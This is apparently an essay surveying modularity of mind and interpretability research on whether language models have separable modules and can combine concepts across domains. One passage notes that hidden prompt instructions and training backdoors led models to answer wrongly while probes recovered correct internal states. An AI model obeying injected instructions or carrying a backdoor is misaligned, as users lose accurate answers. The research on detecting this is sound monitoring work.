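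According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), evolutionary psychologists use a less strict notion of a module than Fodor's and argue that more of the mind is modular than he claimed. On their view, known as massive modularity, even central cognition consists of specialised systems, with separate ones for choosing mates, detecting predators and catching cheats. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* argues that the two main general arguments for this view, both by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, fail.

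Massive modularity need not imply isolated clusters of concepts. *Modularity in cognition* argues that critics ignore functional specialisation, the central reason for positing modules. A system can specialise in one job and still exchange information freely with others. Strict limits on what each module can take as input, rather than specialisation itself, could prevent concepts from combining across modules.

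Weiskopf (2010) uses thoughts and inferences that cross domains to argue that a massively modular mind would fail Evans's generality constraint. For example, we can infer that Sophie is prohibited in the building from "Sophie is a cat", a biological classification, and "cats are prohibited in the building", a social norm. Similarly, following the love affairs in a soap opera requires concepts of mating, of other people's beliefs and of number. If every module accepts only concepts from its own domain, no module can form a thought that draws on all three. A system that accepted any combination of concepts would solve the problem, but it would be the kind of general-purpose system that massive modularity was supposed to replace.

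Weiskopf directed this argument at proposals by Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers. Sperber holds that innate modules can generate new ones through learning, and that some may be as small as a single concept or inference rule. In his account, modules also use one another's outputs as inputs, and the mind adapts to context by changing how it allocates energy among them. This may explain how a modular mind can be flexible, but it doesn't explain free recombination. Allocating energy affects which modules run, not which inputs they accept. A running module can use only its input and its own database, so a chess module and a grief module might share no more than a bridging concept such as "losing".

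Sperber does allow for some general-purpose devices. One candidate is working memory, which holds information of any kind and controls how active it is. But holding two concepts at once doesn't bind them together.

Weiskopf's argument seems sound against a mind made entirely of modules with narrow inputs, but it is weaker against a mostly modular mind with one general means of combination. In *The architecture of higher thought*, Weiskopf accepts that whether a given architecture can achieve generality is a question for argument, and doesn't define modular minds as incapable of it. Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

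### Public language as the link between modules

Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language*, proposes that the grammar of their public language gives people a general means of combining concepts from different domains. Each specialised system produces thoughts about its own domain, and the language faculty assembles parts of them into a sentence that the mind can then reason with. Carruthers thinks this can happen unconsciously, in what Noam Chomsky called logical form, a level of grammatical structure without sound. If the mind also generates the sounds of the sentence, the person experiences the thought as inner speech. The proposal is about how human minds happen to work, so it allows that other creatures might combine concepts by other means.

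The best-known evidence comes from experiments on spatial reorientation. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke (1994) let toddlers watch someone hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, then turned them around with their eyes covered until they had lost their bearings. When the walls are all the same color, diagonally opposite corners look alike, since both have, for example, a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. Making one wall blue distinguishes the two corners, but the toddlers still searched both about equally often. Adults went to the correct corner when one wall was blue.

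In Carruthers's terms, adults, unlike toddlers, could combine the room's shape with the wall's colour in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) tested the role of language by having adults repeat a recorded passage aloud while they did the task. These adults made the same mistake as the toddlers, but adults who repeated a rhythm by clapping did not.

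Later experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe (2002) found that young children who failed to combine the two cues in a small room succeeded in a larger one. Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara (2002) found that fish could use a coloured wall together with the shape of their tank. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008) repeated the test with adults and found that those who were speaking could still use the coloured wall if they were given explicit instructions or were in a larger room. A spatial task without speech interfered with their use of the wall at least as much as repeating words did.

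The results for fish show that some animals can combine shape and colour without language. The adults' errors may have come from a heavy mental load or from failing to notice that the wall was useful. Language may still help people with more complicated combinations, but the original failures no longer look like good evidence for two isolated codes.

Evidence from brain damage also limits which kinds of thought could require language. Carruthers describes a man, studied by Rosemary Varley, who could neither produce nor understand sentences and had lost most of his vocabulary except nouns. He still drove, managed the family finances and passed tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs. Carruthers uses the case to show that much of adult thought survives the loss of language. The case also seems to count against his own proposal, because managing a family's money presumably involves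 combining facts about numbers with facts about people. Perhaps the man relied on routines he had learned before the damage. A better test would give someone with similar language loss a new problem that required facts from two domains.

### Doubts about inner languages

Some critics reject the argument's starting point. Piccinini argues that any inner language needs hardware that can process it, which in biological minds is the nervous system. He argues that neurons don't encode or process information digitally, and that this rules out Fodor's version. He accepts a Nonclassical version, in which some neural representations share part of the structure of natural language but vary by degree, and the brain processes them using more than their grammatical form. He thinks the evidence supports this version only for processes closely connected with natural language.

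If Piccinini is right, there is little reason to posit separate languages of thought for vision and movement, so the argument's first premise is doubtful. Isolated clusters could still exist, because two subsystems whose codes are nothing like language might be unable to use each other's representations. Whether clusters exist depends less on whether a subsystem's code resembles a language than on whether other subsystems can use its representations.

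Adina Roskies and Colin Allen take a different view in a commentary on the article by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues. They call the hypothesis a source of models that are "always wrong, sometimes useful". A model that describes someone's reasoning as a series of inner sentences can predict it well, even though the brain only approximates this process. They also worry that the six properties are too easy to satisfy. Their example is a theory of attention in which the visual system has separate maps for features such as colour and shape, and attention connects the features found at the same place. They argue that this theory is not very language-like but could be said to satisfy several of the properties.

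Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that such maps have none of the six properties. Two separate maps, for instance, are different from one representation with two separable parts. That seems a fair answer to the example, but it doesn't address the broader point. If an inner language is only a convenient description, counting languages partly means counting the descriptions that researchers find useful. One researcher might describe a mind with a single large code and another might describe it with two small ones, even if they agree about which concepts the mind can combine.

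### Which premises apply to a trained network

Specialised parts can develop through learning as well as evolution, which matters for networks because they don't evolve by natural selection, so evolutionary arguments for modules don't apply to them. Sperber gives the example of reading, which people invented too recently for an innate reading module to have evolved. According to the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, people who learn to read all use the same small region of the brain, which was already suited to recognising objects and adapts to recognising words. Training on text from distinct domains could have a similar effect on a network, but only measurements can show whether it does.

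It is unclear whether neural networks have language-like codes. Mandelbaum and colleagues ask whether some of the networks' success comes from implementing such codes, and if so, which symbols and rules they use. Many networks would not meet a strict standard for having such a code. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that some binding methods that multiply vectors together don't preserve the original elements and so lack role-filler independence. The same objection applies to a network that gives "duck" a new direction when the duck is underneath the capybara, although that network still records which animal is on top. A network could therefore combine concepts without having a language of thought in the strict sense.

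Different domains could easily lead a network to learn different features, since game records in chess notation share few words with obituaries. But a language model uses one table of starting vectors for all tokens, and chess columns and memoirs about grief share English grammar and much of their vocabulary. Two domains would have different rules in the relevant sense if the model marked who did what to whom differently in chess and in prose. For example, it might multiply the vector for a captured piece by a matrix A, but the vector for a consoled person by a different matrix B. A later layer that could decode only A would decode sentences about people incorrectly.

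In another commentary on the article by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, David Pereplyotchik points out that, with suitable training, networks can map names to faces or letters to speech sounds. He concludes that two systems can exchange information even if their codes have little in common. But training pushes a model to learn a translation only if the translation improves its predictions on the training text, and few texts require facts about both chess openings and mourning.

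A few examples might be enough if the translation is simple. Suppose the chess features occupy a 200-dimensional subspace, and a part of the network that predicts how mourners behave could use them after multiplying them by a single matrix. The matrix's effect on 200 independent vectors determines its effect on the whole subspace. If the network learned the right matrix from 200 suitable examples, it could translate every other vector in the subspace, even if superposition had packed thousands of features into it. But it might memorise the examples without learning the matrix. And if no single matrix would work, because each chess concept had its own unrelated counterpart, the network would need separate training for almost every concept. It would then probably translate common concepts and miss rare ones, leaving scattered gaps rather than two sealed clusters.

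Carruthers's proposal also has a close counterpart in language models, because a model can write down intermediate steps and then read them. Once it has written "her brother always played the Sicilian, so it will remind her of him", the connection is part of its input, and the model no longer has to find it within its layers. An experiment on whether a model's chess and grief features combine should therefore test the model both with and without written reasoning.

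## What makes a network modular, and whether language models are

A module in a neural network is a part that does one job and can be damaged with little harm to the network's other jobs. Unlike a module in Fodor's philosophy of mind, it need not be closed to outside information. Researchers can look for modules more directly in a trained network than in a brain, because they can switch off any part, run the network again and then restore the part.

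### Double dissociation

If switching off some neurons ruins a model's chess but doesn't affect its letters of condolence, those neurons might be a chess module. Or chess might just be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would ruin it first. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and addressed it by looking for double dissociations. Here, that means finding a second set of neurons whose loss ruins the letters but spares the chess. Fragility can't explain both results, because chess would have to be both more and less fragile than letter-writing.

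Saha and colleagues turn double dissociation into a score. It takes the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy, each on the job that the removed part is meant to do, and subtracts the larger of the two unintended drops, each on the other job:

score = min(intended drops) − max(unintended drops)

A negative result counts as zero.

They calculated this score for small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry a state from each step to the next. Each network received noisy signals about motion and colour, plus a cue indicating which of the two to judge. The intact networks were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Without the part for motion, accuracy was 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Without the part for colour, it was 84.6 per cent on motion and 55.8 per cent on colour. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended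 ones 3.6 and 2.6, so the score is 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or 0.278. The score can in principle reach 1, but it could not go much above 0.37 here because the networks chose between two answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

### Three ways to divide a network into parts

The score depends on what we count as a part. Saha and colleagues consider three possibilities, which we can illustrate with a network of two neurons, n₁ and n₂, that encodes two quantities, a for motion and b for colour.

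- Separate neurons: n₁ = a and n₂ = b. Switching off n₁ removes the motion signal and nothing else.
- Subspaces after a rotation: n₁ = a + b and n₂ = a − b. Switching off either neuron damages both signals, but turning the axes by 45 degrees separates them.
- Subspaces after a linear map: n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b. The direction for a now runs along the first axis and the direction for b runs diagonally, 45 degrees away. No rotation can put them on separate axes, because rotations preserve angles. But subtracting n₂ from n₁ gives a, and n₂ is already b.

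In the last two cases, a researcher removes a part by applying the map, setting the chosen coordinates to zero and mapping the result back. In the last example, setting a to zero leaves both neurons at b, so the colour signal is unchanged.

The three levels are nested, so a network that passes the strictest test also passes the others. Reordering the neurons is a special case of an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), which is a special case of an invertible linear map. Saha and colleagues also limit how unevenly the linear map may stretch the space, because without a limit the map could separate two signals by hugely magnifying a trivial difference between them. All three methods leave a residual, a block of coordinates that belongs to neither job.

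In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many small tasks at once. They found groups of specialised neurons in networks with some activation functions (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies), but not in networks that used tanh, which squeezes every value into the range between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues repeated this with 11 tasks. They compared pointing away from a stimulus with reporting which of two stimuli was stronger, two tasks that share no computation. In networks that used softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, 74 per cent of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in tanh networks.

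The softplus networks scored 0.59 when the researchers divided them by neuron, 0.73 after an orthogonal map and 0.70 after a linear one. The tanh networks scored 0.00 by neuron, 0.37 after an orthogonal map and 0.47 after a linear one. So the tanh networks had separate parts for the two tasks, but the parts were sets of directions that combined several neurons. The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search, since the linear maps include all the orthogonal ones.

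Despite its flexibility, the map failed to split networks in two when the tasks overlapped. The best score for any pair of tasks that shared a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, was 0.05. In the networks that judged motion and colour, maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, compared with 0.26 for maps trained on the real ones. The same network can therefore be modular for one pair of tasks and not for another.

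Even where the double dissociation was clear, the two tasks used some of the same parts of the network. Removing the residual from the networks that judged motion and colour lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent. The parts were also larger than a single direction. One direction predicted the strength of the motion signal fairly well, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The full effect required removing a subspace of about 15 dimensions, out of 256.

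### Grammar and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues give weaker evidence for image and language models, because they didn't remove anything to see how the model's behaviour changed. They tested what each subspace represents by looking up nearest neighbours in it. For example, "The widow consoled her son" has the same meaning as "Her son was comforted by the widow" and the same grammatical pattern as "The knight attacked his rival". The sentence about the knight should be closer to it in a good syntax subspace, and the paraphrase should be closer in a good meaning subspace.

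For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Saha and colleagues measured each subspace's advantage over the other in retrieving its own kind of match, as a fraction of its own success rate. When the subspaces had to consist of whole neurons, the advantage was zero for both. With a linear map, it was 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning. The model's activations therefore contain separable information about grammar and meaning. These results don't show whether the model would start making grammatical mistakes, while still making sense, if it lost the syntax subspace. In their abstract, Saha and colleagues describe the results as dissociations under ablation, but they used ablation only in the recurrent networks, and they name behavioural tests as a next step.

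*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that did change behaviour. The experimenters asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and switched off attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They switched off more heads until the text was classified as resembling Broca's aphasia, in which grammar breaks down, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The classifier was trained on transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Across seven models and two prompts, the experimenters succeeded in 11 of 14 cases for Broca's and 13 of 14 for Wernicke's.

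The sets of heads for the two disorders overlapped substantially, which suggests that grammar and meaning depend on partly shared heads. The result looks like a double dissociation between the two, but the search stopped as soon as the text resembled the target disorder, which could happen even if the other ability was also harmed.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared knowledge of language with the ability to use it. They tested five models on five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional tasks, such as reasoning or recalling facts. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components and connections that can do the task when everything else is disabled.

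Circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with one another or with circuits for functional tasks, so judging by overlap, the models had no single language module. But when Hanna and colleagues used one task's circuit to perform another task, both formal and functional circuits did better on tasks of their own type. Circuits with different parts can apparently do similar work, so low overlap is weak evidence that two circuits differ in function.

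The method of disabling parts of a network also matters. Researchers have often set them to zero. In 2020, for example, Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for modules by learning which weights a network did not need for a given task and setting those to zero. Hanna and colleagues warn that weights and activations are seldom zero in normal operation. Zeroing even an unimportant part may make a model fail, because later layers then receive values unlike any in training. It is safer to replace an activation with its value on another, similar input.

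### Attribution patching and four kinds of reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough search for modules in language models so far, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains. Each domain corresponds to a known network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine reasoning about physical objects and nine reasoning about people.

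Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
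2. Measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is", as the difference between the scores it gives the two words.
3. Use calculus to find the gradient for each neuron, which is how much this preference would change per unit of change in the neuron's activation.
4. Multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts.
5. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task, and rank the neurons.

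In symbols, neuron i gets the score

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original prompt − zᵢ on the alternative) × gradientᵢ

If a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. This score estimates how much of the preference for "are" would disappear if we gave the neuron its activation for "key" instead. A neuron that reacts strongly to the plural but doesn't affect the verb scores zero, because its gradient is zero. A neuron that affects the verb but has the same activation on both prompts also scores zero.

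The method takes far less computation than testing each neuron directly, which would require a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. However, it treats each neuron's effect as linear, which is only approximately true.

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. With 2,000 neurons in each set, two tasks would share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its four groups largely matched the four domains.

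Tasks from different domains share few of their important neurons, but still dozens of times more than chance would produce. Two sets of 2,000 neurons drawn at random from two million would have only about two in common. Some of the shared neurons may do work that any task needs, such as choosing between two candidate answers.

Han and colleagues then tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, such as adding numbers written in digits, and ran the model on another, such as predicting what a piece of code prints. During the run, they gave those neurons the values they would have had on the other prompt in the code pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. (The averages in the model-by-model table are 23.5 and 2.7.)

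The contrast was sharpest for language, where ablation lowered performance by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. The drops were 32.0 and 3.0 points for formal reasoning, and 16.0 and 4.1 for physical reasoning. For social reasoning they were 7.9 and 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the case for a separate social module is the weakest of the four.

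This kind of ablation inflates the drops because it replaces the information in the chosen neurons with information that points to the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average values. Within formal reasoning, the drop shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages. Within physical reasoning, it shrank from 14.9 points to 3.7 and 1.8. Damage within a domain still exceeded damage across domains. The chosen neurons seem to carry information that decides the answer, but other neurons can largely make up for their absence.

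The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. The overlaps in this table are averages over the six models, and the drops in accuracy are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Top neurons counted | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Drop within domains | Drop across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
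| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

At 5 per cent, ablating another domain's neurons reduces accuracy almost as much as ablating the same domain's neurons did at 0.1 per cent. Each domain seems to have a small core of specialised neurons and many others that contribute to several domains.

### Could the tasks themselves produce the pattern?

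Tasks in the same domain resemble each other in ways unrelated to reasoning. Physical questions mention materials, social ones mention feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To check whether wording could explain their result, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the four domains and 0 means chance, grouping by neurons scored 0.78, and grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. When they controlled for similar wording, they found that tasks in the same domain still tended to have a higher overlap in neurons, although the effect was much smaller with the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

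They ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both prompts in a pair right 77 per cent of the time on language tasks but only 3 to 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25. It did worse than guessing because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. GPT-2's important neurons separated language from everything else, but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

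This is good evidence that the prompts and the method don't produce the four groups automatically, but weaker evidence that models develop modules as they learn to reason. Attribution patching identifies neurons that distinguish the two prompts in a pair, and GPT-2 mostly failed to distinguish them, so the method had little to find. Comparing several stages in the training of one large model would be a better test.

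### Academic subjects, languages and code

Another experiment from the same year seems to contradict these results. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for neurons that specialise in an academic subject and found none. Their three models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters each, and a total of 939,008 neurons of the kind that Han and colleagues studied. The four subjects were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

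For each neuron, they measured the average size of its activation on questions from each subject and calculated each subject's share of the total. If a neuron responds equally to every subject, each share is 25 per cent. They counted a neuron as selective if one subject's share was above 60 per cent. No neuron met this threshold, and for 99 per cent of neurons the largest share was 39 per cent or less. Yet a simple probe could identify a question's subject from the activations with more than 85 per cent accuracy.

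When Armstrong and colleagues compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons were selective. They then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference for one of the four, and subtracted the damage caused by switching off the same number of random neurons. In the largest model, the average effect on the chosen language was equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct next token by about 29. The average effect on the other three was almost zero, which makes this a clear double dissociation.

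The neuron sets for the four also overlapped by less than 0.3 per cent. This is much weaker evidence than the ablation results that languages and code have separate machinery, because a neuron's four shares must add up to 100 per cent. A neuron with an unusually large share for Chinese can therefore hardly have an unusually large one for Spanish as well. The sets for academic subjects overlapped by at most 1.6 per cent, although they were not modules.

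Armstrong and colleagues call the damage for academic subjects flat, which slightly overstates how even it was. Switching off a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others, on average. Most of these neurons apparently contribute to all four subjects, but they may contribute slightly more to one.

The neurons for code also affect how well models solve mathematical word problems in English, which someone who knew them only as "code neurons" would not expect. Switching them off lowered accuracy on these problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. Switching off the English neurons had no consistent effect, though one model's accuracy fell by 13 points. With only 150 problems, differences of a few points mean little, but the effect of the code neurons is too large and too consistent to be chance. It also agrees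 with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code use many of the same neurons.

### Why the two results can both be true

Han and colleagues found specialised neurons where Armstrong and colleagues found none, but they measured different things. A neuron's average activation can be the same in every subject even if it is crucial in one of them. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 when an object floats, 1 when it sinks, and 2 on every question about history. If half the objects float, its average is 2 in both subjects, so measuring shares reveals no preference. Attribution patching would give it a high score on questions about floating, because its activation changes with the answer.

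The categories also differ. Han and colleagues grouped tasks by the kind of reasoning they require, while Armstrong and colleagues grouped questions by topic. An exam question in biology or economics may require recalling a fact, doing a calculation or working out the consequences of an experiment. A model with separate modules for calculating and for reasoning about people could easily have none for biology.

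Model size could also explain part of the disagreement, since Han and colleagues' smallest model has more than three times as many parameters as Armstrong and colleagues' largest. Across their three models, Armstrong and colleagues found that the neurons for languages and code were more important in larger models. They note that they did not test still larger models or gradient-based methods. Running attribution patching on the same three models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

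Armstrong and colleagues conclude that modules form only where the training text is divided into different kinds of tokens, such as Chinese and English. Results for larger models suggest that this division isn't necessary, because questions about whether a duck floats and questions about whether a loser feels sad depend on largely different neurons, even though both are in ordinary English.

### Finding modules without naming them first

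All these researchers chose their categories in advance, and may have missed modules that don't match any human category. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm choose the categories. They recorded how active each neuron was on each of many prompts, in a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every prompt. The algorithm sorts the neurons and the prompts into a fixed number of groups and pairs each group of neurons with a group of prompts, so that the neurons are as active as possible on their own prompts. It moves one neuron at a time to the group where it fits best, then does the same for the prompts, and repeats until nothing moves. The measure of fit also rewards groups of similar size, because otherwise the algorithm could put almost everything into one group.

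In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the groups had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues used 20 groups instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. With ten groups in the largest model, the average activity of each group predicted a prompt's category about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for groups from a standard clustering method.

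Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons for academic subjects in small models. Yu and colleagues studied models of similar size, including one that Armstrong and colleagues had also used. Yu and colleagues' method is more sensitive to small preferences because it rescales each neuron's activity by how much that activity typically varies. It can therefore place a neuron in the mathematics group even if the neuron is always very active and only slightly more so on mathematics.

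However, the algorithm always returns the requested number of groups and puts every neuron into exactly one of them, even if every neuron in the network serves every purpose. The groups that Yu and colleagues found show which neurons tend to be active together. We don't yet know whether they are modules, because the researchers didn't switch off the groups to see which abilities the model lost.

### Separate modules can still work together

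Language models appear to be modular to some degree. The evidence is strong for languages and code, and good for a core of neurons specialised in language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. But none of these experiments tested whether a model can combine concepts from two modules.

There is some reason to expect that a model can use several modules together. Han and colleagues suggest that modules develop because they keep different computations from interfering with each other when a model needs several at once. They give the example of the end of a detective novel, where predicting the next word may take logic, an understanding of motives and some knowledge of how bullets travel. They also found that, of the four kinds of neurons, only those for language appear in the early layers, which suggests that the model first parses a question and then passes the result to neurons for reasoning.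 If so, a question about floating ducks already uses two modules, even though their neurons barely overlap.

The usual design of language models makes it easy to pass results on because, as Hanna and colleagues explain, each component receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.

Consider the question "Ali dropped Wei's ring into the lake. How does Wei feel?" Let p be 1 if the physical module concludes that the object sinks, and 0 otherwise. Let s be 1 if the social module concludes that Wei treasures it, and 0 otherwise. A single later neuron can combine them by computing

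ReLU(p + s − 1)

This value is 1 if Wei has lost something precious and 0 if the object floats or Wei never liked it. Switching off the physical module would ruin the model's answers about floating and sinking but not its answers about ordinary feelings, and switching off the social module would do the reverse. The network would show a perfect double dissociation even though it combines the two concepts.

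Removing the later neuron leaves the two modules unchanged, and every experiment that tests one domain at a time gives the same result. But the network can no longer infer that Wei is upset about the ring. To tell these two networks apart, a researcher has to ask questions that need both modules.

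## Whether concepts from different domains combine in language models

Human languages offer a simple way to check whether a model reuses one concept in different settings, because many languages have plurals and past tenses but express them with different words. Armstrong and colleagues found separate neurons for English, Spanish and Chinese, so a model might also have a separate concept of "plural" for each language.

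### One concept of "plural" for many languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for concepts such as number, gender and tense in two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B, trained mainly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and concept, they trained a probe on the model's middle layer, such as one to detect plurals in Turkish. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and used attribution patching to find the 32 latents (entries in the autoencoder's dictionary) that most influenced each probe.

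These sets of latents overlapped by up to 50 per cent between languages for the same concept. One latent was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every latent that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64 per cent, so a fairly small group of latents accounted for most of the drop.

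This ablation shows what the probes rely on, which may differ from what the models rely on. But Brinkmann and colleagues also changed some of the latents while the models were translating, and this altered the grammar of the translations in the intended way. At least some of the shared latents therefore affect the models' output.

Grammatical concepts are an easy case because they have to combine with almost everything. Like "losing" in the earlier example, "plural" could combine with each of two clusters without joining them, so we need evidence about concepts with more specific content.

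### How a model records who lives where

Suppose a prompt says that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru. To represent who lives where, a model must link each person to the right country, as well as having all the concepts active. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

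Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models keep such pairs apart with a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID. It works as follows:

1. The model assigns one tag to the first pair, Greg and Italy, and another to the second pair, Ana and Peru.
2. It adds a vector for the first tag to the activation at "Greg", and a corresponding vector to the activation at "Italy".
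3. It does the same for Ana and Peru with the second tag.
4. When a question asks about Greg, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

In symbols, the activations for the first pair are roughly

h(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₁ and h(Italy) = f(Italy) + c₁

where f gives the vector for the word's content, and b₁ and c₁ are the two halves of the first tag. For Ana and Peru, the halves are b₂ and c₂.

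If this is right, it should be possible to make the model place Greg in Peru instead of Italy without changing the vectors for "Greg", "Italy" or "Peru". Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference c₂ − c₁ by averaging over 500 samples. To exchange the countries' tags, they added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. Their prompts said which country's capital each person lived in, and the model had to name the city. Before the exchange, LLaMA-30b answered at least 99 per cent of questions correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time. Exchanging the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, as expected, because each person's tag then matched the original country again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

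The tags contain nothing about Greg or Italy, so in principle they could bind any two things. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by erasing the tags from prompts with three people and three countries, then inserting tags they had measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the original task, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, and 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The lowest accuracy, 47 per cent, came from a task with attributes several tokens long.

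As noted in the discussion of inner languages, a model might mark relations differently in chess and in ordinary prose, so that a later layer could decode one but not the other. The transfer from shapes to countries is evidence against this for simple attributes. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism, so the tags aren't universal. A tag also records only that two things belong together. The knight and the bishop form the same pair in "the knight attacks the bishop" and "the bishop attacks the knight", so the model needs something more to record which piece is attacking.

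### From tags to whole statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the tags to read complete statements from a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained four probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods. For each country, occupation or food that a probe detected, they chose the name whose tag best matched its own. If the probes detected "Greg", "Ana" and "nurse", they used the tags to tell whether Greg or Ana was the nurse.

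The hard part was measuring how well two tags match. Feng and colleagues erased the tags from a prompt about two people, which left the model guessing between two answers. They then worked out which pairs of small changes, one to a name's activation and one to an attribute's, would make the correct answer more likely again. The result was a matrix H that scores how well any two activations fit together. They used the same score for countries, occupations and foods, and it worked on short stories and Spanish translations as well as on the simple sentences they had used for training.

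So a single set of tags can bind a person to attributes from at least three domains. But these attributes are all ordinary facts about people, and the prompts stated each one, so the model did not have to infer a connection such as an opening reminding someone of a funeral.

Feng and colleagues also found that a model sometimes bound concepts correctly but failed to use the result. When instructions hidden in a prompt, a backdoor from training or a gender stereotype led the model to answer wrongly, the statements they read from its activations were more accurate than its answers. So a model that gives the wrong job for Greg may still have combined "Greg" with "nurse".

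A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks. Retrieving a pair by its place in the order worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of a prompt but was unreliable in the middle, where the models relied on two other mechanisms that gave sharper signals. Experiments that compare pairs of domains should therefore vary the order of the facts. Otherwise, an effect of position could be mistaken for a difference between domains.

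Models may also not combine facts until a question requires it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models descriptions of boxes whose contents changed. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes on the last token could not recover the contents of all the boxes. If the model assembles only the part it needs, a researcher who looks for "Sicilian" and "brother" together before anyone asks about the next move may find nothing, even if the model can combine them.

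### The Jacobian lens

Binding experiments mostly use facts stated in the prompt. To test whether a model can use a concept it has inferred, researchers need to detect that concept and replace it. Anthropic developed a method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and summarised the paper for a wider audience in *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

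The title refers to a theory from neuroscience that the brain consists of many specialised processors that share information through a common workspace. Anything in the workspace is available to all of them. If a language model had such a workspace, a concept could pass through it from a chess module to a grief module.

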